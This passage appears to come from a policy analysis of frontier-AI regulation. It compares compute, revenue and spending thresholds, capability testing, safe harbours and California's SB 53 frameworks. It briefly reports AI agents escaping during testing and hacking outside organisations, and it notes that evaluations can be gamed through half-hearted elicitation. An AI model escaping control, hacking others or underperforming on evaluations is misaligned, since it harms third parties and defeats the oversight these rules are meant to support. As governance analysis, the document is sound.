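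The main legal question so far is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, which has little to do with compute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question in describing an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* finding that this made enforcement over the Hugging Face break-in uncertain. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house. The Commission talks as if it has the power to act. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that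 it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

A developer can therefore know exactly how much compute it used and still not know whether the law covers it. A company might also exploit this uncertainty by using its strongest model only internally and arguing that the model never reached the market. California's SB 53 rules out that argument by covering internal use.

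### Adding a revenue test

SB 53 pairs its compute threshold with revenue above $500 million. Both figures come from the company's own records, so no official has to judge either. Small and very large companies both have little reason to shrink a model to stay under the compute threshold. A small company that passes it faces only light duties, and a very large one would have to keep every model it trains below 10^26 to escape the framework duty.

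Some bunching will probably shift to the revenue threshold. Suppose the full duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales. It would give up as much as $10 million of revenue to avoid the duties, so a company heading for between $500 million and $510 million would rather stop at $500 million. Delaying some deliveries from December to January might be enough. But a company whose revenue doubles or triples every year is unlikely to land in so narrow a range, and would probably leave it the following year. The bunching also does little harm, because a company with $499 million in revenue trains the same model as it would with $501 million.

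The bigger problem is that revenue doesn't measure danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product to sell. A company in that position could pay for several runs of 10^26 operations and still face only the lighter duties under California's SB 53. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, which stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by placing a model in a low-revenue subsidiary, but it presumably doesn't count the revenue of investors who don't control the start-up.

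### Regulating companies by what they spend

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, suggested choosing which companies to cover by characteristics such as their total spending on AI research and development. A threshold on training compute becomes outdated as methods change, and many of the risks come from how a company works, including how it uses models internally and how well it guards its secrets.

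A spending test would apply to the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations, along with distilled models and anything else a covered company builds. Nobody would have to decide whether generating synthetic data counts as training. A company would also know its status long before it planned a training run. It would have no reason to keep any one model small, but some reason to keep its research budget below the line, as French firms stay at 49 employees. A company close to the line might lose little by doing so, because the last few million dollars of a research budget normally bring the least return.

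Companies and regulators could disagree about what counts as spending. A start-up might receive computing power from a cloud company in exchange for shares, buy a data centre and spread the cost over five years, or pay a university for research, and the law would need rules for counting each. A spending test would also cover companies that do nothing of concern. A developer of self-driving cars might spend more than $1 billion a year on AI without ever training a general-purpose model, so the test probably needs a second condition that refers to models.

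Michigan's House Bill 4668 covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. A $5 million model is well below even the European threshold, so a company that meets the $100 million requirement would be covered for almost any serious model. A small team that fine-tunes an open model to be good at helping people make weapons would escape both parts of the test, as well as nearly every other exact test.

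Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also argue for looking at whole companies. They point out that a model can cause harm even if no outsider ever uses it, and that testing models one at a time reveals little about security or how managers make decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan are co-authors, though the paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

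### Compute first, tests second

If compute serves only as a first filter, someone must test what the selected models can do, and the heavy duties apply only to those found to be dangerous.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that 40 models a year pass the filter, four of them are dangerous, and full duties cost $16 million per model. Applying the duties to every model costs $640 million a year. Suppose also that a test costs $2 million per model, catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Testing every model and imposing the duties only on those flagged, 7.2 a year on average, costs about $195 million. This saves about $445 million a year but misses an average of one dangerous model every two and a half years. Testing is therefore the better choice only if the duties would have prevented less than about $1.1 billion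 of harm per missed model, which is close to SB 53's minimum for a catastrophe.

The design also changes who stays below the filter. A developer with a harmless model expects to pay $3.6 million for going over, because of the chance of a false alarm, so it would stop at the filter only if it wanted a model up to 1.24 times the filter's size. A developer that expects its model to fail the test would pay about $16.4 million, so it would stop if it wanted a model up to 1.59 times the filter's size. The models just below the filter would then include more of the dangerous ones than under a plain threshold. This effect should be weaker when developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, which is often the case.

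Once a model crosses the compute threshold, its developer has an incentive to game the test instead of the compute figure. The developer can make a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities, which an outsider would struggle to distinguish from an honest failure. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of checking the company's. They describe four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what a company says to ones that could rule out significant deception. They say nobody can yet carry out the top two.

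Government testers would avoid the conflict of interest, but there are few of them. Uuk puts the safety unit of the EU's AI Office at about 40 people. If evaluating one model took four people two months, the whole unit, working on nothing else, could evaluate 60 a year. Kumar and Manning forecast at least 103 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

### Safe harbours and the European code of practice

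A safe harbour leaves the vague duty in place but names some conduct that always satisfies it. Calfee and Craswell's model can be used to estimate its effect. Suppose the invented firm again faces a penalty of 500 and thinks the requirement is around 100, but the regulator now promises never to penalise a firm that takes 120 units.

| Spread of the firm's beliefs | Precaution without the harbour | Expected cost without it | Precaution with a harbour at 120 |
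|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 114 | 115 | About 114 |
| 20 | About 143 | 151 | 120 |
| 100 | About 218 | 278 | 120 |
| 200 | None | 346 | 120 |

The safe harbour leads the firms that were doing too much to do less, and the firm that had given up to do more. Only the firm that was nearly certain ignores it. Nobody now does more than 120, so the regulator has to be confident that 120 is enough. If the safe harbour were set at 60, all four firms would do 60.

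The harbour also has to be clear. If the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding that a firm aiming for the harbour fell short, the firm's expected cost rises from 120 to 220. The firm with a spread of 20 would then go back to its own judgment and take 143 units, while the two most uncertain firms would still use the harbour.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes close to being a safe harbour. Independent experts prepared it, and signing is voluntary. In August 2025 the Commission published the list of companies that had signed, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but the Commission doesn't promise to accept whatever a signatory does. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and complained that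 the code created legal uncertainty, which is roughly what the model predicts when a harbour is vague. (Meta also said that the code went beyond the Act, so vagueness was not its only objection.)

Parts of the code are vague. Commitment 8 requires developers to allocate responsibility for managing systemic risk, give the people responsible "appropriate" resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of how to interpret this commitment. The study concentrates on the measure that divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, because that measure most needed clarification, and turns it into a detailed checklist.

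The Act is therefore becoming more exact in stages, from a duty to mitigate systemic risk to a code and then to a checklist. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar move from principles towards rules. A checklist is easier to follow and audit, but a company can complete one without anybody becoming more careful. A studied checklist on responsibilities is probably safer to start with than one on weapons tests, since management structures change more slowly than models.

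### Asking in advance

A firm could also ask the regulator what the law requires before it acts. The borderline developer in California, for example, could ask whether its synthetic data count. If the regulator published its answer without naming the developer, the answer would settle the question for other developers too. SB 53 has no such procedure.

Export law offers a form of advance ruling. An exporter can ask BIS to classify a product, and the regulations give the agency 14 days to answer, although it often takes longer. A classification would not have protected Nvidia's H20 from export restrictions, because nobody disputed the chip's performance. Rulings that give firms more protection leave the government less freedom to act. To protect Nvidia, BIS would have had to promise not to restrict the chip for a year or two, and would then have been unable to react as running models became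 more important.

Firms may not often ask a regulator for an advance opinion. The US Justice Department offers opinions on whether a planned deal would break the law against bribing foreign officials, and must answer within 30 days, but it has published fewer than 100 since 1980. Companies are probably reluctant to describe a doubtful plan to a prosecutor. Questions about counting compute are less incriminating, so an AI regulator might get more of them. A developer could still lie about its plans, but there would be a written record of the lie.

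### Duties that rise in steps

Lawmakers can shrink a large notch by starting duties at different compute levels instead of all at one. If they replaced the invented limit, whose duties cost $16 million, with four widely spaced limits that each add $4 million, a developer would stop at a limit only if it wanted a model up to 1.26 times as large, instead of up to 1.58 times.

Assuming, as before, 20 models for every tenfold increase in compute, four models stop at a single limit and lose an average of $5.3 million each, or about $21 million in total. With four limits, eight models stop at one of them but lose only $1.3 million each, or about $11 million in total. Four limits therefore cut the waste roughly in half, although more developers adjust their models a little. Sixteen limits would halve it again, but a legislature would have to agree on 16 numbers, and companies near each one would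 have a reason to dispute it.

The EU and California both have two tiers of obligations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data for all general-purpose models, and adds notification, risk assessment and incident reporting for those with systemic risk. California uses a revenue test to set its second tier. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers for audits too, with a basic level for all frontier developers and a deeper one for the most advanced.

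Different duties may also need different measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, advises lawmakers to choose each threshold to fit the policy's purpose and to allow both the measure and the number to be replaced. Compute suits a duty that begins before training, but the harm done would be a better measure for incident reporting.

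### California's self-written frameworks

SB 53 combines an exact trigger with a vague duty, under which large developers write their own safety frameworks and the state holds them to what they wrote. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into ones the public can enforce.

Two long reports came out in the autumn of 2026. AEI favours the approach, and Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report, see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking what they say. They still treat it as an open question how detailed the frameworks should be, which means that a year after the law passed, developers did not know how much the state expected them to promise. (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to write the Carnegie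 report, has since joined Anthropic.)

Little evidence about compliance is public. California's emergency services office receives the incident reports but will not publish anonymised summaries until 2027. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance.

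The best-known dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. California does not seem to have taken public action on the complaint.

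Nobody appears to have disputed whether OpenAI was covered. The argument was entirely about the vague part of the law, which depended on wording the company had written itself. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A court or attorney general could treat safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers a reason to write clearly. But it would not give them a reason to promise much, so a developer might respond with a clear framework that commits it to very little.

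#### Do the duties reward vague promises?

Fines alone give developers a slight incentive to make vague promises. Suppose a developer makes ten releases a year, promises to run a particular test before each one, and has a 5 per cent chance of missing it each time. It has a 40 per cent chance of breaking the promise at least once in a year, and at California's maximum of $1 million per violation, it expects to pay up to $500,000 in fines. A developer that promises to test "as appropriate" expects to pay almost nothing. But $500,000 is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Being publicly caught breaking a safety law would matter more, and so would the trust of customers and employees, who may prefer specific promises.

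The evidence from companies' behavior is ambiguous. Anthropic loosened some of its commitments a month after SB 53 took effect, as a careful lawyer would recommend, but it gave other reasons. The frameworks had also scored poorly in Stelling and colleagues' 2025 study, before any of these state laws applied to them. Repeating that study on the current frameworks would give much better evidence if it showed that specific promises had become rarer since January 2026, especially if this happened only in the documents that SB 53 makes binding.

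A legislature could respond by requiring certain contents, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a named test for each danger, while letting the company choose the limit and tests. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes something similar for Europe, where officials also enforce criteria that developers partly set themselves. The proposed public taxonomy would reveal decisions such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing, without dictating them. Outsiders could then compare companies and would at least notice vague answers.

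The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could reward companies for promising less, because an audit that only checks whether a company kept its promises is easiest to pass for the company that promised least. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with industry best practice as well, which would remove much of this advantage. The audits would then depend on the auditors' idea of best practice, and somebody would have to supervise the auditors.

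### How the designs compare

In the table below, E marks entries based at least partly on real cases, and T marks those based on theory or on the invented examples.

| Design | Overcompliance | Gaming | Evasion | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption and designation | Slightly lower, since a rebuttal is possible but costly (T) | Slightly less bunching; keeping models in-house may work (T) | Hard to spot a developer that never notifies (T) | Strong powers, but the number has not moved (E) |
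| Compute plus revenue | Low for small companies (T) | A little bunching in revenue, mostly harmless (T) | Hard, because accountants check revenue (T) | The compute part ages (E) |
| Company spending | Higher for big spenders with harmless models (T) | Creative accounting and trimmed budgets (T) | Harder to check at private companies (T) | Does not age as training methods improve (T) |
| Compute filter, then tests | Much lower above the filter (T) | Moves from compute to weak testing (T) | Weak testing is hard to prove (T) | Depends on new tests, because models saturate old ones (E) |
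| Safe harbour | Lower if the harbour is clear (T) | Firms do the listed minimum (T) | Paperwork can hide poor practice (T) | The EU is still clarifying its code (E) |
| Advance rulings | Lower for firms that ask, but few may ask (E, from bribery law) | Firms can design up to the ruling (T) | A false description leaves a record (T) | Good, unless rulings bind the government for long (T) |
| Duties in steps | Lower at each step (T) | More developers adjust, by smaller amounts (T) | Same as for a single threshold (T) | More numbers to update (T) |
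| Self-written frameworks | Depends on how much a developer promises (T) | Ambiguous wording has already caused a dispute (E) | Hard to detect without insiders (T) | Very good, since companies revise their own rules (E) |
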